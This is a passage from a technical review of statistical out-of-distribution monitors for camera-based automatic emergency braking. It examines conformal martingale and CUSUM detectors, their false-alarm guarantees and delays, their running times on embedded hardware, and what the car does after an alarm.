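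p = (number of calibration scores at least as high + 1) / (number of calibration scores + 1).

The smallest p-value is then 1/2,041, which multiplies the capital by 22.6 at ε = 0.5. Cai and Koutsoukos's published formula omits the correction, so implementations should add it.

The best value of ε depends on the shift, which nobody knows in advance. The simple mixture martingale avoids the choice by averaging over all of them:

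M = ∫₀¹ ∏ εpᵢ^(ε−1) dε.

It gives about 165 for three p-values of 0.01 and 0.40 for three of 0.5.

Both martingales grow only if there are many small p-values, so they can miss fog. If the autoencoder reconstructs foggy images unusually well, their p-values are close to 1, and the capital shrinks even though the danger is increasing. The plug-in martingale of Fedorova and colleagues estimates the distribution of past p-values and bets on whatever peak it finds, so it could in principle detect unusually low scores. But in normal driving, a run of similar images also produces similar p-values, and the martingale would bet on those too.

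### Forgetting the past

A player who bets from the start of a drive will have lost almost all their capital by the time a shift occurs. The factor averages 1 only because of rare large wins, so the typical capital falls steadily. At ε = 0.5, the natural logarithm of the capital drops by an average of 0.19 per normal image, or about 13,900 in an hour. Even if every p-value after a shift were 1/2,041, the player would need about 4,500 images, or nearly four minutes, to get back to the starting capital. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes the same problem of recovering lost capital.

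The standard remedy is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which raises an alarm when the capital has grown by a factor of at least c since its lowest point. The related Shiryaev–Roberts test adds up the growth factors since all earlier times instead of using only the largest, so it raises alarms sooner and more often. *Testing randomness* (2019) proves that the expected time to the first false alarm is at least c for both tests if the data are exchangeable.

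Cai and Koutsoukos built two detectors from these parts. The autoencoder detector draws N random sets of latent variables for each image, reconstructs the image from each, and computes a p-value for each reconstruction. It combines them into a mixture martingale Mₜ for that image and then applies a CUSUM test over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log Mₜ − δ).

The detector raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold τ. Subtracting a constant δ from each log Mₜ lowers the sum during normal driving. With δ = 6 and τ = 156, images with log Mₜ = 10 add 4 each and trigger an alarm after 40 images, while images with log Mₜ = 40 add 34 each and trigger it after five.

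Deep SVDD gives just one score per image, so its detector computes the mixture martingale over a sliding window of the last N images and raises an alarm when log Mₜ exceeds τ. The detector needs no CUSUM test because older images drop out of the window.

### The 200 test runs

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both detectors on the 200 simulated approaches described earlier, 108 with normal rain and 92 with heavier rain. They stopped each run at the first alarm and measured the delay from the moment the rain passed level 20.

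| Detector | Settings | False alarms in 108 normal runs | Misses in 92 rainy runs | Average delay (images) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoder | N = 5, δ = 5, τ = 42 | 2 | 0 | 17.91 |
| Autoencoder | N = 5, δ = 5, τ = 49 | 0 | 0 | 19.84 |
| Autoencoder | N = 10, δ = 6, τ = 156 | 0 | 0 | 18.65 |
| Autoencoder | N = 10, δ = 10, τ = 106 | 0 | 0 | 19.30 |
| Autoencoder | N = 20, δ = 16, τ = 250 | 2 | 0 | 17.63 |
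| Autoencoder | N = 20, δ = 18, τ = 240 | 0 | 0 | 18.46 |
| Deep SVDD | N = 5, τ = 8 | 2 | 0 | 15.12 |
| Deep SVDD | N = 5, τ = 9 | 1 | 0 | 20.85 |
| Deep SVDD | N = 10, τ = 12 | 1 | 0 | 14.38 |
| Deep SVDD | N = 10, τ = 14 | 0 | 0 | 17.78 |
| Deep SVDD | N = 20, τ = 16 | 1 | 0 | 12.02 |
| Deep SVDD | N = 20, τ = 17 | 0 | 0 | 13.29 |

No setting missed a rainy run, and none raised more than two false alarms. Average delays ranged from 0.6 to just over 1 second. Deep SVDD with a window of 20 images was the fastest, probably because a longer window can add up weaker evidence. The CUSUM test matters a great deal for the autoencoder. Cai and Koutsoukos report in their 2022 article that log Mₜ values for normal and rainy images overlap by about 32%, so a threshold on single images would have caused many false alarms.

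Part of the delay comes from the rain, which rose by only 0.1 to 0.5 levels per image. Eighteen images after passing level 20, it had reached a level between 22 and 29, which is still close to the training range. A sudden change would be faster to detect. But even if every p-value after the shift were 1/2,041, the lowest the corrected formula allows, the autoencoder detector would need three to five images, depending on its settings. Deep SVDD would need roughly three to seven, because its window still contains normal images at first. The tightest case in the requirements allowed four images, so some of these settings would be too slow for it however extreme the shift.

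### What the runs can prove

With zero false alarms in 108 normal runs, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 2.7% per run, the upper bound at 95% confidence. At that rate, 108 runs in a row would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. The same calculation for zero misses in 92 runs gives an upper bound of 3.2% on the miss rate.

The 108 normal runs add up to less than 13 minutes of driving, so the upper bound corresponds to about 14 false alarms an hour. Drivers might tolerate one false alarm every 3,400 hours, according to the estimate from the Hyundai recall. Showing that rate at the same confidence would take about 10,000 hours of driving without a false alarm, or more than five million runs like these.

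Even the 2.7% is too favourable, because it assumes that Cai and Koutsoukos fixed the settings before they saw the test runs. They say they chose δ and τ by a simple search for an average delay under 25 images, and their 2022 article adds a second criterion of fewer than two false alarms. Several of the settings in the table don't meet this criterion because they have two. Neither article describes separate runs for the search, so it apparently used the same 200 runs that the table reports. In that case, the absence of false alarms is partly a result of picking settings that had none.

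The choice of threshold matters because the margin is small. For deep SVDD with a window of 10, a threshold of 12 caused one false alarm, 14 caused no errors, and 15, the value tested in the 2022 article, missed one rainy run. New runs could easily shift this range. The threshold search also used rainy runs, so the thresholds suit gradual rain and may not suit a new kind of vehicle or low sun.

Yang, Kaur and colleagues later evaluated the autoencoder detector on the same simulated brake in *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees* (2024). They trained it on 33 runs with rain between 0 and 10 and tested it on 100 others. It caught all 74 runs with heavy rain but raised false alarms in 2 of the 26 normal runs, or 8%. This is above the 2.7% bound, but it is a rough figure because there were so few normal runs.

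### One witness asked ten times

The theory behind the martingale requires p-values that are independent and uniformly distributed. The N reconstructions of an image don't provide them, contrary to what Cai and Koutsoukos wrote in 2020, because they all come from the same image. If that image contains a road sign that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly, every reconstruction will have a large error.

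About one normal image in a hundred has a p-value of 0.01 or less, so a single p-value of 0.01 is weak evidence, and it gives a mixture martingale of only 4.5. If ten reconstructions of the same image all have a p-value of 0.01, the martingale is about 180 million, even though the ten p-values are not independent evidence. In their 2022 article, Cai and Koutsoukos correct the claim that these p-values are independent and uniform, but say that they remain useful for detection.

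Deep SVDD uses a different image for each p-value, but the car barely moves between images. The 2020 paper argues that in a short window the images differ mainly by random noise, so they are approximately exchangeable. That may be true, but the guarantee requires them to be exchangeable with the calibration images as well as with each other. For example, ten nearly identical images of an unusual but harmless bridge would all get the same small p-value.

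The 2022 article examines this by measuring the autocorrelation of the scores, which is how strongly a score resembles the one a given number of images earlier. The autocorrelation falls below 0.1 after nine images, and Cai and Koutsoukos conclude that the window should be longer than nine images. But a longer window still contains neighbouring images, whose scores are correlated. To get nearly independent p-values, the monitor would have to use only every tenth image, and a window of ten p-values would then last about five seconds, which is most of the approach.

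The reported false-alarm rates are far higher than the theory allows. If all the p-values were independent and uniform, a detector with a CUSUM threshold of τ would process at least e^τ images on average before its first false alarm. At τ = 42 and 20 images a second, that is more than two billion years. With this threshold, the detector raised two false alarms in under 13 minutes of normal driving. For deep SVDD with τ = 16, the theory allows at most one false alarm in about nine million windows on average, but the detector raised one in about 15,000.

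The 2022 article recommends shuffling all the images before dividing them into training and calibration sets. If both sets contain images from the same drive, many calibration images will be nearly identical to training images, and the autoencoder will reconstruct them better than it would images from a new drive. The calibration scores will then be too low, and normal images on the road will seem more unusual than they are. Keeping all images from a drive in the same set avoids this.

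All p-values also depend on the same calibration set, so if that set happens to contain too few strange examples, every p-value will be too small. Bates and colleagues calculate the effect on Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent p-values. With three times as many test inputs as calibration examples, a test designed for a 5% error rate has an error rate of 20.5%. A monitor with 2,040 calibration images would reach that ratio after 6,120 test images, or about five minutes of driving. The effect is negligible in a window of 20 images, so it matters mainly for monitors that accumulate evidence over a whole trip.

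A martingale can still be a good score when its value no longer translates into a probability, but the developer then has to set the alarm threshold from recorded drives. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) suggests setting the threshold by computer simulation even when the theory does apply, because the proven bound on false alarms is conservative.

### Conformal methods for video

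One way to deal with dependence between images is to treat a clip as a single example, as *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) does with clips of 16 images. It randomly doubles each clip's speed, shuffles it, reverses it, reverses only its second half, or leaves it unchanged. A network trained on normal clips then guesses the change, and the error of its guess is the nonconformity score. The network should guess worse when things move in unfamiliar ways.

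The score can therefore reveal problems that no single image shows. If the camera freezes, it keeps sending the same normal image, and the perception network keeps reporting the same distance while the car gets closer to the obstacle. Kaur and colleagues found that the autoencoder and the β-VAE, which score one image at a time, detected frozen cameras poorly, while CODiT did well.

CODiT also did well on changes in appearance. On CARLA drives with gradually thickening fog, its AUC was 0.997, against 0.861 for the optical-flow detector from the previous section and 0.520 for the autoencoder. The β-VAE was slightly better for snow (0.975 against 0.967). However, Yang and colleagues got an AUC of 0.955 in fog with the same type of autoencoder, so its poor result here may be due to the training data or set-up rather than the method.

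To make the calibration examples independent, Kaur and colleagues take one random clip from each of 13 calibration drives. This is sound, but it shows how little independent data a set of drives contains. The smallest possible p-value is 1/14, or 0.07. To get below that, they repeat the procedure with 20 random changes and combine the resulting p-values with Fisher's method:

p = t × Σ (−ln t)ⁱ / i!, with i from 0 to 19,

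where t is the product of the 20 p-values. They prove that the chance of a false alarm on a clip is at most the chosen limit. The proof assumes that the 20 p-values are independent, but all 20 come from the same clip. A normal clip with unusual motion could score badly after every change, which is the problem of the ten reconstructions again.

In experiments by Kaur and colleagues, the share of false alarms matched the chosen limit on average, but they tested only limits from 5% to 50%. They report short detection delays, between 0 and 1.4 clips for fog, snow and darkness, at a setting that flags 5% of normal clips. Because a new clip starts at every image, that setting produces one false alarm a second. They also acknowledge that their guarantee covers only a single clip. Extending it to a sequence of clips would require a fresh calibration set each time, which is impractical in a moving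 car.

Yang and colleagues, who include Kaur, avoid the independence assumption by replacing Fisher's method with the harmonic mean:

p = n / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ).

They compare the result with a critical value that depends on n and the desired false-alarm rate. Their nonconformity score is the distance from a new image to the most similar of 141 stored training images, measured by visual similarity rather than raw pixel differences. With windows of six images and a limit of 1%, they detected all 74 runs with heavy rain and had no false alarms in the 26 normal runs. Their AUC was 0.972, against 0.891 for the autoencoder. They also detected all 27 runs in which the obstacle was a bicycle, although the training data contained only cars. The average delay for rain was zero, but the delay was measured from rain level 20 and the training images only went up to level 10, so the images were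 probably unfamiliar well before the measurement began.

The harmonic mean is robust, but it never accumulates evidence. Six p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.01, while the power martingale at ε = 0.5 would turn them into odds of 15,625 to 1. The combined value can't be lower than the smallest p-value, and with the 1,000 calibration images that Yang and colleagues used, no p-value can be lower than 1/1,001. Their 1% limit applies to each window, so on its own it would allow 720 false alarms an hour.

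A successor to CODiT, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024), extends the guarantee to a whole drive of any length. It combines the p-values of all the overlapping clips with a harmonic, arithmetic or geometric mean, or with the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of clips. This is the right kind of guarantee for a car, but it gets harder to use as the drive gets longer. After an hour, the Bonferroni method raises an alarm only if a clip's p-value is at least 72,000 times smaller than the limit for the drive. The harmonic mean would dilute the low p-values from one dangerous second with those from thousands of normal ones.

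Several of the same researchers have since proposed monitoring safety directly. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Kaur and colleagues (2025) argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs has limited use because such inputs do not necessarily make the system unsafe. For a brake, monitoring safety would mean predicting whether the car will stop in time.

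### Bounding the detector's errors

The conformal guarantees above limit only false alarms. Prashant and Easwaran (2022), in *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, aim to bound the detector's error on unfamiliar images. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound states, with a given confidence, that the error rate is at most a given value. They draw samples from the latent distribution of a variational autoencoder, count how often the samples violate the detector's conformal constraints, and derive the bound from that count. They then check it on images from CARLA.

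As with the 108 runs, if n independent samples produce no errors, the error rate is below ln(1/δ)/n with confidence 1 − δ. For example, if about 3,000 samples produce no errors, the rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Samples from an autoencoder are far easier to produce than drives, so the bounds can be much tighter.

As with the detection guarantee for transitions, the main weakness is that the assumptions may not hold for the shifts the car will meet. There is no reason to expect an autoencoder trained on light rain to generate a realistic overturned truck, and agreement with CARLA images supports the bound only for the conditions in those images.

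### How fast can an alarm be?

There is a mathematical limit to how far a developer can reduce both false alarms and delays. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove this limit for independent observations in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*. They distinguish between limiting the chance that a monitor ever raises a false alarm and guaranteeing a long average time until the first one. The second requirement suits a car that drives for years, because keeping the chance of a false alarm fixed over an unlimited time would force the monitor to become ever more cautious.

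They show that with the existing conformal CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts tests, the delay can grow with the square root of the average number of images before a false alarm. The requirement derived from the Hyundai recall was one false alarm in 240 million images. Its square root is about 15,500 images, or 13 minutes of driving (the exact delay also depends on a constant factor). Their new method in effect starts a fresh martingale at every image, so that earlier losses don't weigh on later evidence, and combines the results. Its delay is approximately

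log(average number of images before a false alarm) / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shifted and the normal data. They prove that no method can do better when the number of images is large.

For 240 million images, the logarithm is 19.3. If the scores follow a normal distribution and a shift raises their average by 1.2 standard deviations, as in Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's simulations, D is 1.2²/2, or 0.72, and the delay is about 27 images, or 1.3 seconds. That is fast enough for only two cases in the table of time limits: the dry motorway, which allows 1.7 seconds, and the pedestrian on a dry road at 50 km/h. Meeting the 13-image limit for the wet motorway would require a shift of 1.7 standard deviations, and meeting the four-image limit for the wet town street would require 3.1. The formula is only a rough guide for delays this short, and it assumes independent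 images. Consecutive images from a real camera repeat much of the same information, so the shift would probably have to be larger.

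## Running the monitor on the car's computer

A monitor can make braking less safe even if it never raises a false alarm, because it usually runs on the same processor as the perception network and delays it. Both typically have to finish before the next image arrives. If the perception network finishes late, the car may brake late for an obstacle that the network would have recognized. The monitor's alarm may also come too late to help if the monitor misses this deadline.

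Safety depends on a monitor's response time, which includes both its calculation and any wait for other tasks. Most published times for monitors are execution times, which measure only how long the calculation takes when no other task is using the processor.

### Times on a desktop graphics card

Cai and Koutsoukos timed the components of their 2020 rain experiment on an RTX 2080, a graphics card for desktop computers.

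| Component | Median time per image |
| --- | --- |
| Perception network | 3.9 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 2.2 ms |
| Autoencoder, 5 reconstructions | 18.7 ms |
| Autoencoder, 10 reconstructions | 37.4 ms |
| Autoencoder, 20 reconstructions | 75.2 ms |

The camera delivers an image every 50 ms. Cai and Koutsoukos describe the detectors' times as "much smaller" than this interval. That is true of deep SVDD, but the autoencoder with 20 reconstructions takes 75 ms. If it processed every image, it would fall another 25 ms behind with each one and finish the last image of a seven-second approach 3.5 seconds late. If it always took the latest image, it would skip about one in three.

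The extra reconstructions also help very little. Among the settings without false alarms, going from 5 to 20 reconstructions shortened the average detection delay from 19.84 to 18.46 images, or by 69 ms. But each image takes 57 ms longer to process, and a delay counted in images doesn't include that time. Each reconstruction adds about 3.75 ms, which suggests that the program ran them one after another. A graphics card can process several at once, so a better implementation might be much faster.

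### The brake as a yes-or-no decision

A car's computer is usually much weaker than a desktop graphics card. Yuhas and Easwaran therefore designed the monitor and the object detector together for a Jetson Nano, a small computer with 2 GB of memory. Their braking system makes a yes-or-no decision for each image, stopping the car if the object detector finds a vehicle or pedestrian or if the monitor raises an alarm.

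They use a fault tree, which works backward from a failure to the combinations of events that can cause it:

- Missed braking requires an obstacle and two failures. The object detector overlooks the obstacle or misses its deadline, and the monitor raises no alarm or misses its deadline.
- False braking requires a clear road and only one error. Either the object detector reports something that isn't there, or the monitor raises an alarm.

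An alarm on a clear road counts as false braking even if the image really is out-of-distribution. Adding a monitor can therefore only reduce missed braking and increase false braking, apart from its effect on the object detector's deadlines. To weigh one against the other, Yuhas and Easwaran define risk as probability times severity, added up over both failures:

risk = 3 × P(missed braking) + 1 × P(false braking).

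Missed braking gets a severity of 3 because it can cause a head-on collision, and false braking gets 1 because another vehicle may hit the car from behind.

A monitor is useful only if its alarms tend to come when the object detector fails. Suppose that 50 of 100 images show an obstacle, and that the detector misses it in 10 of them and reports a nonexistent obstacle in 2 of the 50 clear images. If a miss counts three times as much as a false stop, the risk is 3 × 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.32. A monitor that raises alarms on 30% of all images at random would prevent 3 of the 10 misses but stop the car on about 14 more clear images, raising the risk to 0.37. If it caught 8 of the 10 misses with the same number of false stops, the risk would fall to 0.22.

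Yuhas and Easwaran assume that the results of the monitor and the object detector are independent as long as both meet their deadlines, because they trained the two networks separately. But heavy rain should affect both networks. The assumption understates the monitor's benefit if rain that causes the object detector to fail also triggers the monitor, and overstates the benefit if both networks miss the same problem.

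Yuhas and Easwaran also assume that stopping always avoids the hazard, that correct decisions carry no risk, and that results for successive images are independent. They acknowledge that the last assumption is unrealistic, since rain in one image usually means rain in the next. The system discards late results.

### Searching for the best combination

Yuhas and Easwaran took the images from 100 CARLA clips of city driving and added ten levels of artificial rain, from 0% to 90%. They trained both networks on images with 0% and 10% rain and treated anything above 10% as out-of-distribution, because the object detector began to perform worse there. This makes the boundary more meaningful than one based only on which images the developers collected.

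The search could change five things: the input image sizes of the object detector and the monitor, the type of monitor (β-VAE or reconstruction error), and the alarm threshold of each network. Larger images generally make the networks more accurate but slower. Changing an image size means retraining a network, so trying every combination would take too long. Yuhas and Easwaran used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the designs tried so far and uses it to pick the most promising one to train next. Changing a threshold requires no retraining, because the program can apply any threshold to stored scores. In 75% of trials, the search found the best design within 30 rounds.

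Average processor use could not exceed that of the best object detector running alone. The Jetson Nano ran the networks one at a time, starting with the monitor, because the object detector would otherwise have occupied the graphics processor for nearly the whole interval.

| | Object detector alone, 4 images a second | With monitor, 4 images a second | With monitor, 3 images a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
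| Risk | 0.6337 | 0.2104 | 0.2735 |
| Object detector's image size | 192 × 192 | 160 × 160 | 384 × 384 |
| Monitor's image size | – | 64 × 64 | 16 × 16 |
| Share of time the processor is busy | 93% | 92% | 66% |

At 4 images a second, the best design freed computing resources for the monitor by shrinking the object detector's images. The β-VAE monitor always gave a lower risk than the monitor based on reconstruction error, which often missed its deadline because it also has to run a decoder. At 5 images a second, no design met the requirements.

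Yuhas and Easwaran describe the result as a 42.3% reduction in risk, which is the difference between the two values (0.6337 − 0.2104 = 0.4233). Relative to the original risk, the reduction is 67%.

The risk at 3 images a second is 30% higher than at 4, which gives an idea of the noise, because more time per image should not make the best design worse, except that late results can prevent some false braking. The search may have missed a better design, or the training runs may have turned out differently. The drop from 0.63 is much larger than this 30% difference.

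### How far to trust the result

Two of the published formulas favour the design with the monitor. For the object detector alone, the formula counts every missed deadline as missed braking, even if the road is clear. With the monitor, it counts missed deadlines only if there is an obstacle.

The other problem is more serious. The formula for missed braking with the monitor multiplies the object detector's rate of overlooked obstacles by

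P(no alarm) − P(no alarm | object detector late),

where "no alarm" includes a late monitor. The monitor runs first, so whether the object detector is late should make little difference to it. The two terms are then almost equal, and the obstacles that the object detector overlooks nearly vanish from the risk. The correct factor is the probability of no alarm when the object detector is on time. If the calculations used the formulas as printed, the true improvement is smaller than two thirds, and there may be none. If these are only printing errors, the result stands.

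Even if the reported results are accurate, the best design brakes far too often. Yuhas and Easwaran say that false braking accounts for most of the remaining risk, so its probability must be above 0.105, or more than one image in ten. At 4 images a second, that means at least one false stop every 2.4 seconds on average. Eight of the ten rain levels are out-of-distribution, so many of these stops may follow correct alarms, but they would be just as dangerous for the driver behind.

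The risk measure also doesn't penalize unnecessary braking enough. Any visible vehicle or pedestrian counts as an obstacle, even one outside the car's path. A brake that stops the car at every image never misses an emergency, and its risk equals the share of images without an obstacle. If 80% of the images showed a vehicle or pedestrian, which is possible in a busy simulated city, this useless brake would score 0.20, slightly better than the best design.

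Four images a second is also slow for a car, which travels 6.6 m between images at 95 km/h and 3.5 m at 50 km/h. If an obstacle appears just after one image, the next image may come up to 250 ms later, and the result can take another 250 ms. In that time, a car at 95 km/h travels 13 m. The strictest requirement worked out earlier, for a pedestrian on a wet road at 60 km/h, left 200 ms for detection, less than the 250 ms between images.

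The study's more general lesson, which doesn't depend on the exact numbers, is that developers should choose the monitor and the perception network together, because the best network for a car without a monitor may be too slow for a car with one.

### Making the monitor faster

The simplest way to reduce the monitor's running time is to leave out the decoder. Feng and colleagues timed three monitors on a workstation. The one based on reconstruction error, which needs a decoder, took 12.7 ms per image. The β-VAE and optical flow monitors, which need only encoders, took 7.2 ms and 7.6 ms.

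Neural networks normally calculate with 32-bit numbers. Quantization converts these to 8-bit integers, which cuts the memory a network needs to about a quarter and lets it run on chips built for integer arithmetic. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding an Edge TPU, Google's small accelerator for neural networks, to a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a cheap single-board computer.

| Monitor | 32-bit, Raspberry Pi alone | 8-bit, with accelerator |
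| --- | --- | --- |
| β-VAE | 230.5 ms | 20.6 ms |
| Optical flow | 149.4 ms | 58.3 ms |
| Reconstruction error | 346.5 ms | 492.0 ms |

The β-VAE became 11 times faster. Optical flow sped up less because the Raspberry Pi still needed 31.7 ms to calculate the motion. Reconstruction error became slower because the accelerator could not run most of the decoder, so the data had to travel back over a USB cable. Detection accuracy fell slightly for all three.

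The fast optical-flow monitor is a reduced version of the one that did so well in the earlier comparison. The original uses six flow fields and took about half a second on the Raspberry Pi, so Feng and colleagues cut it down to one flow field. When they trained both versions on real driving images and tested them on hazardous motion in the Synthia simulator, the original had a precision of 0.792 and the reduced version 0.372, meaning that most of the reduced version's alarms were false.

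Using smaller images also saves time. In *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022) used a genetic algorithm to choose image size, colour and scaling method. The algorithm repeatedly combines and alters the best settings found so far. It reduced the β-VAE's response time by 37.5% and its AUC by 3.5%. For optical flow, it reduced response time by 51.2% and AUC by 0.7%. The best β-VAE settings all used greyscale images. Even at 29 × 29 pixels, the combined AUC for rain and brightness was 0.802, compared with 0.831 for the original 224 × 224 colour images.

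Rain and changes in brightness affect the whole image, so they remain detectable at low resolution, but small objects do not. The pedestrian in the earlier example, 40 m away and 5 pixels tall in a 224-pixel image, would be less than one pixel tall at 29 × 29 and just over one pixel tall in the 64 × 64 images of the co-design study. A monitor this small could warn of heavy rain but could hardly recognize an unfamiliar object in the road.

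Yuhas and colleagues also found that some apparent optimizations slowed the monitor down. On the Jetson Nano's graphics processor, using 16-bit numbers made the β-VAE slower in two of three software layouts, probably because converting the numbers took time. Splitting the monitor into separate processes also made it slower.

Moving a monitor to a new chip can break it. The Edge TPU did not support one of the β-VAE's activation functions, and the replacement could not output negative numbers. But the network outputs the logarithm of each latent variable's variance, which is usually negative. With the replacement, the latent variables no longer separated rain from brightness. Yuhas and colleagues fixed this by having the network output the variance itself. Developers should therefore repeat the detection tests on the chip the car will use.

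Distillation, a newer method, trains a small network to imitate a large one. In *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025) removed half the units from each layer of an encoder and trained the smaller encoder to produce the same latent variables. Extra constraints keep each variable tied to its cause, such as rain. They ran the smaller encoder on the Jetson Nano's main processor because they assumed another network would be using the graphics processor. Distillation cut the time per image from 131.8 to 54.3 ms and the encoder's size from 12.4 to 4.4 MB.

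Rahiminasab and colleagues say that this preserves performance, but the AUC fell from 0.97 to about 0.86 for rain and from 0.88 to about 0.80 for an unfamiliar background. That is a large drop for a monitor that still takes longer to run than the 50 ms between images.

### Trials on small robots

*Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform* (Yuhas, Feng and colleagues, 2021) tested a β-VAE monitor on a Duckiebot, a small two-wheeled robot that drives through a model town. The robot carried a Raspberry Pi 3B+ without an accelerator. In each of 40 runs, it followed its lane toward an obstacle 70 cm away and was supposed to stop when the monitor raised an alarm.

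The robot hit the obstacle in 5 runs, a success rate of 87.5%. In all five, the monitor had received at least one image that scored above the threshold before the collision, but it finished calculating the score too late to prevent the collision. The median execution time was 542 ms, but the last two calculations before each collision took between 621 and 1,328 ms. The operating system had no real-time extension, which would have limited how long other tasks could delay the monitor. A test of accuracy on stored images would have counted all five runs as successes.

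The threshold was also low, at the 80th percentile of normal scores, so about one normal image in five would trigger a false alarm. With a higher threshold, the robot would probably have hit the obstacle more often.

In *Demo Abstract*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022) ran an optical-flow monitor, an object detector and a lane follower together on a Duckiebot with a Jetson Nano and a real-time extension. They dropped confetti in front of the robot to imitate snow, and the monitor stopped the robot in time. On a clear track, the robot reached the end without a false alarm.

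The monitor took 53 ms on average when it ran alone. When it ran alongside the lane follower and the object detector, its response time stayed below the limit of 800 ms. That was fast enough for a slow robot, but a car at 50 km/h travels 11 m in that time. The lane follower still met its deadlines, but the object detector, which took 163 ms on its own, slowed drastically. Yuhas and Easwaran believe the processor was close to fully loaded and the 2 GB of memory was full, so the computer had to keep moving data in and out of storage. In a car, such a delay in the object detector could cause the missed braking that the monitor is meant to prevent.

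### Current hardware

Small computers have become much faster. The Jetson Nano performs about 0.47 trillion floating-point operations a second. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which tested traffic-sign recognition in a car, reports that its successor, the Jetson Orin Nano, performs up to 67 trillion 8-bit operations a second and costs $399. The two figures count different kinds of operation, but the gain is still large. *Toward Deep Representation Learning for Event-Enhanced Visual Autonomous Perception* (2026) reports that a network that estimates time to collision runs in 4.55 ms on the related Orin NX. The small networks in the co-design study would probably process well over 5 images a second on such hardware.

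But perception networks have grown as well. The network in *AurigaNet* (2026) handles several perception tasks at once but processes only about 5 images a second on an Orin NX with 32-bit numbers. Lower precision typically makes such networks 1.5 to 2 times as fast, which would still mean 10 images a second at most. Models that plan the whole drive are slower still. On the more powerful Jetson AGX Orin, the two models in *Trailblazer-F* (2026) took 1.7 and 5.1 seconds per decision, and a new method reduced these times to 0.87 and 3.7 seconds. Even the reduced times are too long for emergency braking, and a monitor that shares a processor with such models may be delayed for a long time.

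Giving the urgent task priority helps only partly. A neural network runs on a graphics processor as a series of small programs, and an urgent one often has to wait for a less urgent one to finish. The tasks also compete for memory. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *UrgenGo* that an image-based object detector took 30% longer in its slowest 5% of cases when it shared a graphics processor with a lower-priority 3D detector. Their scheduler keeps updating how urgent each task is and holds back less urgent ones. On a self-driving bus with 11 chains of tasks, it reduced the share of missed deadlines by 61% compared with the best earlier scheduler.

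Another option is to reserve part of the processor for the monitor. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) compares ways to do this on Nvidia hardware. The strongest method divides both the computing units and the memory, but it isn't available on the small Jetson computers. Green Contexts, a newer software method, can split the eight computing units of an Orin Nano equally between two networks. The networks still share the memory, so one can slow down the other.

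A safety argument needs an upper limit on the response time, and an average or a long test without delays doesn't provide one. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026) proposes a way to calculate the worst-case response time for tasks on a graphics processor and describes existing methods as limited in scope.

A separate computer avoids most of these problems. *SENTIL* (2026) reports a two-hour drive of a real autonomous vehicle in which a $55 Raspberry Pi 4 checked 60 safety rules 85 times a second. A check took 9.57 ms on average, and none of the 612,000 checks missed its deadline. This monitor evaluates logical formulas and doesn't run a neural network on images. A similar computer could probably handle a range check or a small transition detector for the braking controller. A camera monitor would need a more powerful computer with its own connection to the camera.

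## Choosing what the car does after an alarm

An alarm means that the learned component may be wrong, but it usually doesn't indicate the kind of error. The perception network may have overlooked a pedestrian or reported one that isn't there. The car can brake, withhold braking, switch to a simpler rule that uses radar, slow down early, or warn the driver and hand over control. The best choice depends on how often each kind of error occurs and on who else can correct it.

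### Brake or hold back?

Published systems differ in what the car does after an alarm. Yuhas and Easwaran stop the car whenever their monitor raises one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system for a simulated car. If SMIRK detects a pedestrian in an out-of-distribution image, it rejects the detection and does not brake.

To compare the two rules with invented numbers, suppose that a brake misses 5% of emergencies and brakes falsely in 0.1% of ordinary encounters, such as passing a pedestrian on the pavement. Its monitor flags 80% of each kind of error. Of the cases that the brake handles correctly, the monitor flags 1% of ordinary encounters and 2% of emergencies.

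If the car brakes on every alarm, misses fall to 20% of 5%, or 1%, because only the unflagged ones remain. But it also brakes in another 1% of ordinary encounters, so false braking rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. If the car withholds braking on every alarm, false braking falls to 20% of 0.1%, or 0.02%. But it also fails to brake in 2% of the emergencies it had recognized, so misses rise to 5% + 2% × 95%, or 6.9%.

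Real emergencies are rare, which changes the comparison. The last two columns assume one emergency for every 10,000 ordinary encounters.

| Response to an alarm | Misses per emergency | False braking per ordinary encounter | Misses in 100 emergencies | False stops in 1,000,000 ordinary encounters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore it | 5% | 0.1% | 5 | 1,000 |
| Brake | 1% | 1.1% | 1 | 10,990 |
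| Withhold braking | 6.9% | 0.02% | 6.9 | 200 |

Compared with ignoring the alarm, braking on alarms prevents four misses and adds 9,990 false stops, or about 2,500 per prevented miss. Withholding braking on alarms prevents 800 false stops and adds 1.9 misses, or about 420 false stops prevented per extra miss. Braking is therefore the best rule if a miss is more than 2,500 times as bad as a false stop, withholding is best if it is less than 420 times as bad, and ignoring the alarm is best in between.

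With the three-to-one weighting that Yuhas and Easwaran use, braking on alarms would be worthwhile only with at least one emergency for every 12 ordinary encounters. Emergencies are rarer than that on real roads, but a simulated test set can easily contain that many. In a test with 1,000 emergencies and 1,000 ordinary encounters, braking on alarms would cut total errors from 51 to 21 and would look clearly better.

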